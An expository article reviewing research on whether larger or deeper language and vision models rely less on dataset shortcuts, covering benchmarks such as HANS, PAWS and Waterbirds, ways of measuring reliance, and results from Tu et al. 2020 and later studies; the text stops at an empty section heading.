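# Are larger or deeper models more robust to dataset shortcuts?

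## What a dataset shortcut is, and how size, depth and reliance are measured

A dataset shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in a model's training data but not in general. In a common example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so an image classifier can label cows well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Many papers call such a feature spurious. The core feature, in this case the cow itself, defines the label and still predicts it when the data change.

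Neural networks often rely on shortcuts, and research so far gives no single answer on whether making them larger helps. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that larger language models did better on one test for shortcuts but hardly better on another. Some experiments on synthetic data have found that deeper networks rely on shortcuts more. These results conflict partly because the networks themselves differ, and partly because papers use "larger" and "robust" for different quantities.

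### Shortcuts and counterexamples

Shortcuts are easy to miss when the test data come from the same source as the training data. In a toy experiment, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that kept this arrangement, but fell to random guessing when location no longer indicated the shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on a test set from the same source, so finding out which one the network uses requires test pictures on which the rules give different answers.

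Geirhos and colleagues call the decision rule a "shortcut". Others use the word for the feature and speak of a model's reliance on it. This second usage is more convenient for measurement because reliance comes in degrees. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) connects the two. In its terms, a correlation is spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the task as its designers intend it, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. These correlations may exist in the world, as between waterbirds and water, or come from sampling, as when one photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. Which features are relevant depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird the shortcut.

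The main language example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it also contains every word of the hypothesis. Word overlap is the shortcut, and who did what to whom is the core feature. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the pairs with complete overlap in a large training set. The premise implied the hypothesis in 2,158 pairs and did not in 261, so a model that predicted implication from overlap alone would be right on 89% of them.

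The 261 pairs are counterexamples, meaning training examples in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label (Tu and colleagues call them minority examples). They are the only training examples that penalise reliance on overlap, but a network can fit 133 of them without reducing that reliance. In those 133, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so the network can learn a second shortcut about negation and keep the first.

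### The datasets that recur

That count is from the training set of MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. For *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took premises from ten genres of American English and paid annotators to write three hypotheses for each, one definitely correct (labeled entailment), one that might be correct (neutral) and one definitely incorrect (contradiction). The corpus has 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. McCoy and colleagues suspect that any inference dataset written by crowd workers would have few counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut.

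HANS is a challenge set for measuring reliance on overlap, meaning a test set with examples on which that shortcut gives wrong answers. It contains 30,000 pairs generated from simple sentence templates, and every hypothesis consists of words from its premise. HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, non-entailment. Half of the pairs are true entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

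QQP, or Quora Question Pairs, is a dataset of about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. Only about 1,000 pairs have exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so sharing the same words is again a shortcut. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, made the matching challenge set by swapping words inside real sentences ("Can a bad person become good?" against "Can a good person become bad?") and having five people judge each pair. The version built from QQP has only 677 test pairs. Across all the pairs of that version, 31.3% are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" should score about 31%. BERT, a language model from Google, scored over 90% on QQP after training on QQP alone, but only 33% on PAWS, close to what the shortcut alone would give. Because following the shortcut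 gives different scores on the two challenge sets, 45% would be a poor result on HANS but a real improvement on PAWS.

Two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, are used to test whether vision models rely on shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The same paper adapted CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, so that the label is hair colour (blond or not) and the shortcut is gender. The combinations of label and shortcut divide each dataset into four groups, and *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists their sizes.

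| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

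The shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA are less alike than papers tend to suggest. In Waterbirds, both backgrounds predict the type of bird, since 98% of the birds on land are landbirds and 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds. In CelebA, 98% of men are non-blond but only 24% of women are blond, so gender is a good predictor for men, while predicting that a woman is blond would usually be wrong even on the training set. How reliably a feature indicates the label (its predictivity) also differs from how easily a network can extract it (its availability), and experimenters can't freely set either one in photographs.

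### Ways of training

BERT is trained in the usual two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, a network learns from unlabelled data before it is trained on the task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, selected 15% of the word pieces, hid most of these and trained the network to recover the originals. The network also learned to judge whether one sentence followed another in the original text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, adds a new output layer and continues training on labelled examples of the task. Every weight may change during this stage.

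A network trained from scratch skips pretraining, so its weights start at random values and it learns only from the labelled examples. In-context learning replaces fine-tuning with a few solved examples in the prompt of a large language model, which then answers the next case with its weights unchanged. A shortcut can therefore be in the pretraining text, the fine-tuning set or the prompt, and a larger model does not necessarily respond to all three in the same way.

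Results also depend on the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples (empirical risk minimisation), so a rare group has little effect on it. Reweighted training divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data. On Waterbirds, this gives a waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. In overparameterised networks, which can fit every training example without error, the weights can have little effect, because multiplying a loss near zero by 62 still gives a loss near zero.

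### Depth, width and parameter count

Depth is the number of layers. Width is the number of units in each layer. In a transformer, the architecture of BERT and nearly all large language models, width is the length of the vector that represents each word piece. The parameter count is the number of trained weights, and it grows with both depth and width.

For a transformer the relation is simple. Write L for the depth and H for the width. Each layer first applies attention, which lets word pieces exchange information. Three matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value, which takes 3H² weights, and a fourth matrix projects the result back, which takes H² more. A small feed-forward network then expands the vector to four times its width and shrinks it again, for 4H² + 4H² = 8H² weights. The sum is 12H² per layer, so that

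weights besides embeddings ≈ 12 × L × H².

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) defines model size as this quantity, which doubles when depth doubles and quadruples when width doubles.

BERT comes in two standard sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers of width 768, which gives 12 × 12 × 768², or about 85 million, weights. BERT-large has 24 layers of width 1,024, which gives about 302 million. BERT-large therefore has 3.56 times as many weights, with a factor of 2 from depth and 1.78 from width. It also has 16 attention heads, the parallel units within the attention step, where BERT-base has 12. If BERT-large relies less on a shortcut than BERT-base, that comparison alone can't show whether the layers, the width or the total number of weights made the difference.

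Devlin and colleagues also trained a BERT with 12 layers and width 1,024, which lies between BERT-base and BERT-large and can help separate the effects of width and depth. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.4% for the base model to 85.7% with the extra width, and then to 86.6% with the extra layers. Width accounts for more of that gain, though adding the layers first might have split it differently. These are ordinary accuracies, not results on a challenge set, but a study of shortcuts could use the same design. In *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) released 24 small BERTs, one for each combination of six depths from 2 to 12 layers and four widths from 128 to 768. Researchers can therefore compare models that differ only in depth or only in width.

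It still changes the parameter count, however. Holding that count constant means making deeper models narrower, and the effect of doing so depends on the measure used. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600, where loss means error at predicting text. Performance after fine-tuning is more sensitive to the model's shape. Aßenmacher, Schulze and Heumann (2021), in *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models*, compared BERT-style models of about 7.1 million weights by their average score on three language tasks, including MNLI and QQP. A deep, narrow model with 36 layers scored 75.9. A model with 2 wide layers scored 72.3 with two attention heads and 78.4 with eight, so the ranking depended on the number of attention heads, which most comparisons of depth and width never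 mention.

A model's parameter count also depends on whether it includes embeddings, the table that assigns a starting vector to each word piece. In small models, embeddings make up most of the parameters. The smallest model in Turc and colleagues' grid has 4.4 million parameters, but the formula counts only 0.4 million of them. Going from 2 layers to 12 at that width multiplies the formula's count by six but the total by less than 1.5. In Kaplan and colleagues' plots, loss seemed to depend strongly on the number of layers when embeddings were included, but models of nearly all depths fell on one curve when they were left out.

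Whether a model's size includes its embeddings still affects conclusions. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines how fast the best model size and the best amount of data grow with computing power. In two-layer transformers, the two grow at nearly equal rates if embeddings are counted, but if they are not, the exponent for model size is almost twice that for data. In image work, "size" can refer to width alone. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) enlarged their models by making them wider, not deeper.

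### Three measures of reliance

Challenge-set accuracy is the simplest measure of reliance and the usual one in language research. Interpreting a score requires comparing it with the floors above and then splitting it by label. A model that scores 60% on HANS may be right on all the true entailments and on only 20% of the rest, which is still heavy reliance. Small differences between model sizes on PAWS mean little, because the test set has only 677 pairs and a score near 40% has a standard error of almost two points from sampling alone. HANS has far more pairs, but they come from 30 templates and vary much less than 30,000 independent sentences would.

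Worst-group error is the standard in image work. One computes the error rate in each group and reports the highest:

worst-group error = max over groups g of (share of examples in g that the model gets wrong).

High average accuracy on Waterbirds can hide poor accuracy on the worst group. A rule that uses only the background would label 95% of the training images correctly but get every waterbird on land wrong, for a worst-group error of 100%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 50 layers, by ordinary training. It did better than that rule on the worst group, but its accuracy there was still only 60.0%, compared with 97.3% on average. On CelebA, the figures were 41.1% and 94.8%. Both networks had fitted practically every training image, including the counterexamples. A network can memorise 56 waterbirds on land one by one, so it can evidently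 fit the counterexamples without learning the core feature.

The weakness of this measure is that it depends on the smallest groups. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so the 41.1% has a standard error of nearly four points. The score also depends on which kinds of example the group contains. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which still uses both datasets, one training method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the kinds of example within the minority group changed. How researchers choose the model they report matters too. That paper selects models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, whereas Tu and colleagues select by accuracy on ordinary data, which gives a robust model no advantage.

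The third measure is the drop, which is accuracy on clean inputs minus accuracy on inputs where the shortcut points to the wrong answer. It works best when the same inputs exist in both versions. Subtracting a HANS score from an MNLI score is harder to interpret because MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so random guessing scores 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS.

The drop can disagree with challenge-set accuracy about which of two models is the more robust. The following numbers are invented.

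| | Clean accuracy | Challenge-set accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Larger model | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

The larger model scores ten points higher on the challenge set, but its accuracy also drops by ten points more. It still loses more when the drop is measured as a share of clean accuracy, at 33% against 29% for the smaller model. The drop widens whenever clean accuracy rises by more than challenge-set accuracy, and larger models usually gain a good deal on clean data. The larger model is the better choice for data where the shortcut fails, although its larger drop is a reason to call it more reliant on the shortcut. A small drop doesn't by itself show that a model is good, since a model that guesses at random on both versions has a drop of zero.

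## Model size and challenge-set accuracy in Tu et al. 2020

Tu and colleagues compared two sizes of BERT with two sizes of RoBERTa, a later model with the same architecture that was trained on about ten times as much text (160 GB against 16 GB). BERT-base has 110 million weights and BERT-large has 340 million. They also included a BERT-base trained from scratch. They fine-tuned each model on MNLI and tested it on HANS, and separately fine-tuned each on QQP and tested it on PAWS.

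Tu et al. fine-tuned for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set, and kept the checkpoint from each run that was most accurate on held-out ordinary data. The table gives mean accuracy over five random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | HANS | PAWS | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from scratch | 49.9 (0.2) | 40.6 (1.9) | 67.9 (0.5) | 83.0 (0.7) |
| BERT-base | 62.5 (3.4) | 36.1 (0.8) | 84.5 (0.1) | 90.8 (0.3) |
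| BERT-large | 71.4 (0.6) | 40.1 (1.8) | 86.2 (0.2) | 91.3 (0.3) |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1 (0.9) | 42.6 (1.9) | 87.4 (0.2) | 91.5 (0.2) |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.1 (1.6) | 39.5 (4.8) | 89.1 (0.1) | 89.0 (3.1) |

### Size and pretraining on HANS

The large models are more accurate than the base models on HANS, by 8.9 points for BERT and 3.0 points for RoBERTa. With five runs per model, the standard errors of these gains are about 1.5 and 0.8 points, so neither gain looks like chance variation between seeds.

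Changing the pretraining helps more than increasing the model's size. Going from BERT to RoBERTa adds 11.6 points at the base size and 5.7 at the large size, and RoBERTa-base beats BERT-large with well under half as many weights. The larger size and RoBERTa's pretraining each add less when the other is already in place. RoBERTa-base also beats BERT-base on all three kinds of example in HANS. It gains 12.7 points on lexical overlap, where the hypothesis reuses words of the premise in any order, and 11.2 on subsequence, where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. It gains 10.9 on constituent, where the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran". These gains are nearly even, although Tu and colleagues describe the improvement as mainly on lexical overlap.

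The extra text may not explain all of this, because RoBERTa's developers also trained it for longer and dropped BERT's task of judging whether one sentence follows another. The versions that Tu and colleagues used also differ in vocabulary, since only their BERT ignores capitalization.

The effect of size is also hard to isolate. Tu et al. tested only two sizes per family, too few to show the shape of a trend. The large models have both more layers and wider ones, so the experiment could not support a claim about depth, and Tu et al. make none. They also used batches of 32 examples for the base models and 16 for the large ones, so a large model made about 24,500 weight updates per epoch on MNLI, against 12,300 for a base model. Since longer fine-tuning raised HANS accuracy in the same paper, part of the apparent benefit of size may come from those extra updates.

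### The weaker result on PAWS

On PAWS, the larger size raises BERT's accuracy by 4.0 points but lowers RoBERTa's by 3.1. The drop has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it could easily be chance. RoBERTa-large also did worse than RoBERTa-base on ordinary QQP data, where its accuracy varied by 3.1 points between runs, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 for the other pretrained models. Tu and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to this variance. One or more runs probably trained badly, in which case the drop on PAWS is little evidence about whether a larger RoBERTa relies more on word overlap.

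More surprisingly, the model without pretraining scores 40.6%, as high as BERT-large and higher than BERT-base. The balance of labels could explain this. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach et al., 2023) reports that 71.8% of the PAWS test set is labelled "not a paraphrase". Always answering "paraphrase" therefore scores 28.2% on the test pairs, slightly below the figure for the whole collection, while random guessing scores 50%. A model that applies the shortcut imperfectly will make some random errors, which can raise its score above 28% even if it has learned nothing about word order. The model trained from scratch gets 17% of ordinary QQP pairs wrong, so its PAWS score may reflect only such errors. A four-point rise in a larger model could have the same cause, and overall accuracy can't show whether it does.

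### How much the same model varies

All these comparisons assume that five runs give a fair picture of a model, which is doubtful on HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each time. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small output layer differed.

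Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS non-entailments in the lexical overlap category, it ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The range was wider for one type of non-entailment, with accuracy between 0% and 66% on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on non-entailments in the other two categories varied less, but mostly because BERT-base almost always failed on them, with means of 5% for subsequence and 13% for constituent.

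Lexical overlap non-entailments make up a sixth of HANS. Raising accuracy on them from 5% to 55% would raise the overall score by about eight points if accuracy on the rest of the test set stayed fixed. That is nearly as much as Tu and colleagues gained by going from BERT-base to BERT-large, so the result of comparing one run of each size could vary widely.

Averaging helps, but the runs may not scatter evenly around one typical value. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured the loss along a straight line between the weights of pairs of fine-tuned BERTs. Models that did well on lexical overlap were in a different low-loss region from models that did badly, with a barrier of higher loss between them. If runs split this way, a mean over five seeds depends heavily on how many ended up in the better region.

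Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, attribute most of the instability on HANS and similar test sets to correlation between examples, since a model tends to get similar examples right or wrong together.

Large models may need more seeds than small ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. This fits the trouble Tu and colleagues had with RoBERTa-large on QQP, but the pattern doesn't hold for every task. In their runs on HANS, BERT-large varied less than BERT-base.

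### HANS across more sizes

Two later studies added smaller models, and their results look more like a threshold than a steady trend. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned six sizes of BERT on MNLI, along with RoBERTa and ALBERT, a BERT variant that reuses one set of weights across its layers. They trained each model with two programs, a standard one from Hugging Face and one of their own. The brackets again show standard deviations, here over 3 to 16 runs.

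| Model | Layers × width | Weights | HANS, standard program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 × 128 | 4.4M | 50.0 (0.0) | 50.0 (0.0) |
| BERT-mini | 4 × 256 | 11.3M | 51.0 (0.0) | 52.3 (0.3) |
| BERT-small | 4 × 512 | 29.1M | 50.4 (0.1) | 51.1 (0.3) |
| BERT-medium | 8 × 512 | 41.7M | 51.0 (0.3) | 52.0 (0.4) |
| BERT-base | 12 × 768 | 110M | 54.0 (0.8) | 69.0 (4.0) |
| BERT-large | 24 × 1,024 | 340M | 72.0 (2.0) | 77.8 (2.4) |
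| RoBERTa-base | 12 × 768 | 125M | 73.1 (1.1) | 77.7 (1.7) |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 × 1,024 | 355M | 80.0 (0.6) | 82.1 (1.0) |
| ALBERT-base | 12 × 768 | 11M | 66.6 (0.8) | 69.2 (2.2) |
| ALBERT-large | 24 × 1,024 | 17M | 70.6 (2.9) | 70.5 (1.6) |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, the number of weights grows almost tenfold and accuracy on MNLI climbs from 64% to 80%, but accuracy on HANS stays at chance. BERT-medium is twice as deep as BERT-small and has the same width, but because both models score at chance on HANS, comparing them can't show whether depth helps or hurts.

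ALBERT-base is a more informative comparison because it has about as many parameters as BERT-mini but the depth and width of BERT-base. It beats BERT-mini by more than 15 points on HANS, so a model can evidently do well there with few parameters. This comparison can't separate the effects of depth and width, and ALBERT's pretraining also differed from BERT's.

The choice of program matters about as much as size. Changing it raises BERT-base from 54% to 69%, with the same architecture and pretrained weights, and cuts the benefit of BERT-large over BERT-base from 18 points to 9. Bhargava and colleagues also found published HANS scores for ordinary BERT-base ranging from 50.0% to 62.5%, and the highest matches Tu and colleagues' result. Published scores still vary, and *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports 52.4% for BERT-base after ordinary training.

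Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, concentrated on the lexical overlap category and reported the two labels separately. They fine-tuned each model six times and took the median. These are their results after six epochs on MNLI, with the mean of the two labels added. (The paper prints a gap of 4.2 for RoBERTa-large, but its own two scores give 7.2.)

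| Model | Entailment | Non-entailment | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-mini | 63.7 | 35.3 | 49.5 | 28.4 |
| BERT-medium | 70.8 | 33.7 | 52.3 | 37.1 |
| BERT-base | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 7.2 |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by the gap in accuracy between the labels. By that measure BERT-base is slightly better than RoBERTa-base, which is hard to accept because BERT-base is close to guessing on both labels. Mean accuracy across the labels gives a more sensible ranking, which agrees with Bhargava and colleagues. The BERT models up to base size are near chance, and BERT-large is well above it.

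The effect of model size also depends on training time. After one epoch, RoBERTa-large got 81.4% of the non-entailments right and RoBERTa-base only 9.7%, a difference of 72 points. By the sixth epoch, the difference had shrunk to 16 points. Much of the larger RoBERTa's apparent advantage after a short run therefore comes from learning faster. For BERT, however, the difference between the two sizes stayed at about 24 points.

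Bandel and colleagues trace the advantage of size to pretraining. They gave BERT and RoBERTa recent Wikipedia sentences and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts hidden words. BERT-large's perplexity was 4% lower than BERT-base's on the most probable sentences and 15% lower on the least probable. For RoBERTa, the differences were 8% and 33%. Larger models may therefore be better prepared to learn from rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, though the experiment did not involve shortcuts.

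Fine-tuned models have gained surprisingly little accuracy on HANS from growing beyond a few hundred million weights. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion weights. The best scores were 98.9% on lexical overlap, 71.2% on constituents and 70.3% on subsequences, so no single model can have averaged more than about 80%, roughly what Bhargava and colleagues got with RoBERTa-large. The paper also gives 98.9% for HANS as a whole, but the category scores rule that out. Better training data seems to have helped more than size. T5 with 11 billion weights, fine-tuned on the newer inference dataset WANLI, showed no serious drop in any of the three categories.

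### Models that learn from a few examples

Size matters more when labelled examples are scarce. Mosbach and colleagues tested OPT, a family of Meta language models all trained on the same text, in seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on just 16 examples from RTE, a small inference dataset, repeated this with ten different draws of examples, and tested on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The model with 2.7 billion weights beat the smallest by only about 3 points, while those with 6.7, 13 and 30 billion beat it by about 12, 14 and 9 points. Accuracy again improves past a threshold, but this threshold is more than ten times the size of BERT-large, so it can't be a fixed number of weights and must depend on the model family and on how much data the model learns from.

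In-context learning gives a similar result. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-2 scored 54.8% on HANS and MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion weights, scored 51.6%. Adding examples raised MT-NLG's score to 73.2% but did not improve GPT-2's.

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights and found that accuracy on HANS rose with each step in size. They also pretrained an 8-billion and a 70-billion model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens (word pieces) and tracked them during training. By the end, the smaller one was no better than chance on either HANS or MNLI. A model that can't yet do the ordinary task can't resist the shortcut, so part of the improvement with size on HANS must be improvement at inference in general. Fine-tuned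 BERTs avoid this problem because even the small ones do well on MNLI.

### PAWS across more sizes

Tu and colleagues' overall accuracies on PAWS were hard to interpret, and separate scores for the two labels help. In Bandel and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-base correctly rejected 21.9% of the non-paraphrases after six epochs of training on QQP, and RoBERTa-large rejected 23.9%. This small gain came with a larger one on true paraphrases, so the gap between the labels widened. By Bandel and colleagues' measure, the larger model therefore relied slightly more on overlap.

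ELECTRA, another pretrained model of the BERT type, did improve with size. The small version rejected 10.6% of the non-paraphrases, the base version 35.1% and the large version 42.0%. Accuracy on true paraphrases hardly changed between small and base, so the gain between those two did not come from answering "not a paraphrase" more often for all pairs. Both have 12 layers, but the small version has a width of 256 and the base version 768. The extra width therefore reduced reliance on the shortcut, unless some difference in pretraining was responsible.

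Bandel and colleagues disagree with Tu and colleagues, concluding that the benefit of size is consistent and more than marginal. Their HANS results support this. On PAWS, the claim holds for ELECTRA but hardly for RoBERTa, and even ELECTRA-large reached only 56.6% overall. That is still higher than the best of the 19 models that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned, which scored 50.9% on PAWS and about 93% on QQP. None of the 19 was an ELECTRA model, but some were more than thirty times as large as ELECTRA-large.

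Mosbach and colleagues saw no clear trend with size on PAWS, and most of their models did worse on QQP itself than a constant answer would. They also quote a PAWS score of 73.7% for a prompted GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, from *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022). That is far above any of the fine-tuned models here, though always answering "not a paraphrase" would have scored 71.8%. Si and colleagues also tried a GPT-3 variant with 6.7 billion weights and an earlier variant with the full 175 billion, and both did far worse on QQP and PAWS.

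## Counterexamples as the explanation for robustness in Tu et al. 2020

Pretrained models do better on HANS than models trained from scratch. Tu and colleagues argue that this is because pretraining helps models generalise from the few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. They reject the explanation that the variety of pretraining text lets models extrapolate to sentence patterns missing from the fine-tuning data.

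Tu and colleagues found counterexamples in both MNLI and QQP. MNLI has 727 non-entailments with complete word overlap (0.19% of the training set), and QQP has 247 pairs that use the same words but are not paraphrases (0.07%). McCoy and colleagues counted far fewer in MNLI (261), presumably because the two papers matched words differently.

Model size matters only indirectly in this account. A larger model might learn more from the same counterexamples, but without them it should follow the shortcut like any other model.

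### Removing counterexamples from MNLI

The most direct test is to remove the counterexamples before fine-tuning. Tu et al. ranked MNLI's non-entailment examples by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, then removed increasing numbers of those with the highest share. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random.

Removing high-overlap non-entailments from the training data lowered accuracy on HANS for every model. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pretraining, though RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others. Removing random examples did not change accuracy, which rules out the smaller training set as the cause. Removing only non-entailments also raises the share of entailments, but only from a third to about 36%, which is probably too small a change to push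 a model to chance.

However, the 6.4% amounts to about 25,000 examples, 35 times the 727 strict counterexamples, and includes roughly a tenth of all non-entailments. In most of these examples, the hypothesis has at least one word that the premise lacks. Since accuracy kept falling as they were removed, models probably also learn from examples that are only close to being counterexamples.

A finding by Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, fits this. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and tested it on SNLI, an older inference dataset. The model got only 13.3% of the non-entailments right when overlap was complete, but 83.0% when overlap was between 80% and 100%. So after ordinary fine-tuning, BERT applies the shortcut almost only when overlap is complete, and the near misses in MNLI may be the reason.

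The same paper challenges the counterexample account with a result about a training method from *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019). The method adds a second round of fine-tuning on only hard examples, which a simple model either never learned or learned and then forgot. With 66,000 of these from MNLI, the second round raised BERT-base from 63.9% to 73.8% on HANS and RoBERTa-base from 73.3% to 78.9%. If counterexamples were responsible, deleting them from the 66,000 should undo the gain. Rajaee and colleagues found that deleting them made little difference, even when they removed every non-entailment example with at least 80% overlap.

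They conclude that counterexamples are not the main reason the method works. That is a fair conclusion about the second round, but the first round still included every counterexample in MNLI. A model that has already learned something from them may only need more training on hard examples of any kind. Testing whether counterexamples explain the robustness would require removing them from both rounds.

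### Why PAWS needs more counterexamples

QQP has counterexamples too, so Tu and colleagues need to explain why pretraining and size help so little on PAWS. They argue that PAWS-like patterns are harder to learn and that QQP's 247 counterexamples are too few. To check this, they fine-tuned models on 11,990 examples from PAWS, and separately on the same number from HANS. All the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly and reached only about 90% with the full training set, which is almost fifty times the number of counterexamples in QQP.

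PAWS sentences are also longer than HANS sentences (20.7 words on average against 9.2) and more deeply nested grammatically (11.4 levels against 7.5). Both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base did worse on PAWS as sentences grew longer and more nested.

The PAWS result is convincing, but the HANS result is weaker evidence. A random split puts every HANS template in both the training and the test part, so a model can reach 100% by recognising templates. McCoy and colleagues raised this possibility about their own experiment, which added HANS-like examples to MNLI. When they left out some kinds of example, models transferred what they had learned to some of the missing kinds but could still fall back on word overlap for others. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) reports that training on HANS examples also helped on a different challenge set for word overlap,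 but only on sentences about as long as those in HANS. Counterexamples from templates evidently teach models something narrower than how to work out who did what to whom.

Training on PAWS alone also measures how hard the core feature is to learn without a competing shortcut. A model fine-tuned on QQP must instead learn that feature from a few hundred examples, while word overlap already works for nearly all the others.

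In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied this competition directly. They measured a feature's availability by its description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values using a classifier that is learning to predict them. A classifier learns an available feature quickly, so the description is short. The relative availability of the core feature is the shortcut's description length divided by the core feature's, so a value above 1 means the core feature is easier to learn.

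They then built 20 small datasets in which a model had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Each paired a core feature, such as agreement between subject and verb, with a shortcut, such as sentence length. They varied the share of counterexamples from 0 to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which a model became nearly perfect. The easier the core feature was relative to the shortcut, the lower this share tended to be. The rank correlation between relative ease and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

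The share of counterexamples needed can vary widely with the core feature. Lovering and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, counterexamples making up 0.1% of the data were enough. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples.

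This is the best current explanation for the difference between HANS and PAWS, but the 20 datasets include neither, and Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that availability is the cause. It also suggests that a larger model will need fewer counterexamples if pretraining makes grammatical relations easier to extract from it, relative to word overlap. But the experiment compared families of models and did not vary size within a family.

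Word overlap may be especially hard for models to stop relying on because it is relevant to the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compares it with punctuation, which has no bearing on whether one sentence implies another. When models were trained with methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts, punctuation became harder to extract from their internal vectors, but overlap remained as easy to extract or became easier. A model can learn to discard punctuation, but it has to learn when overlap is not enough, which probably takes more varied counterexamples.

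### Longer fine-tuning

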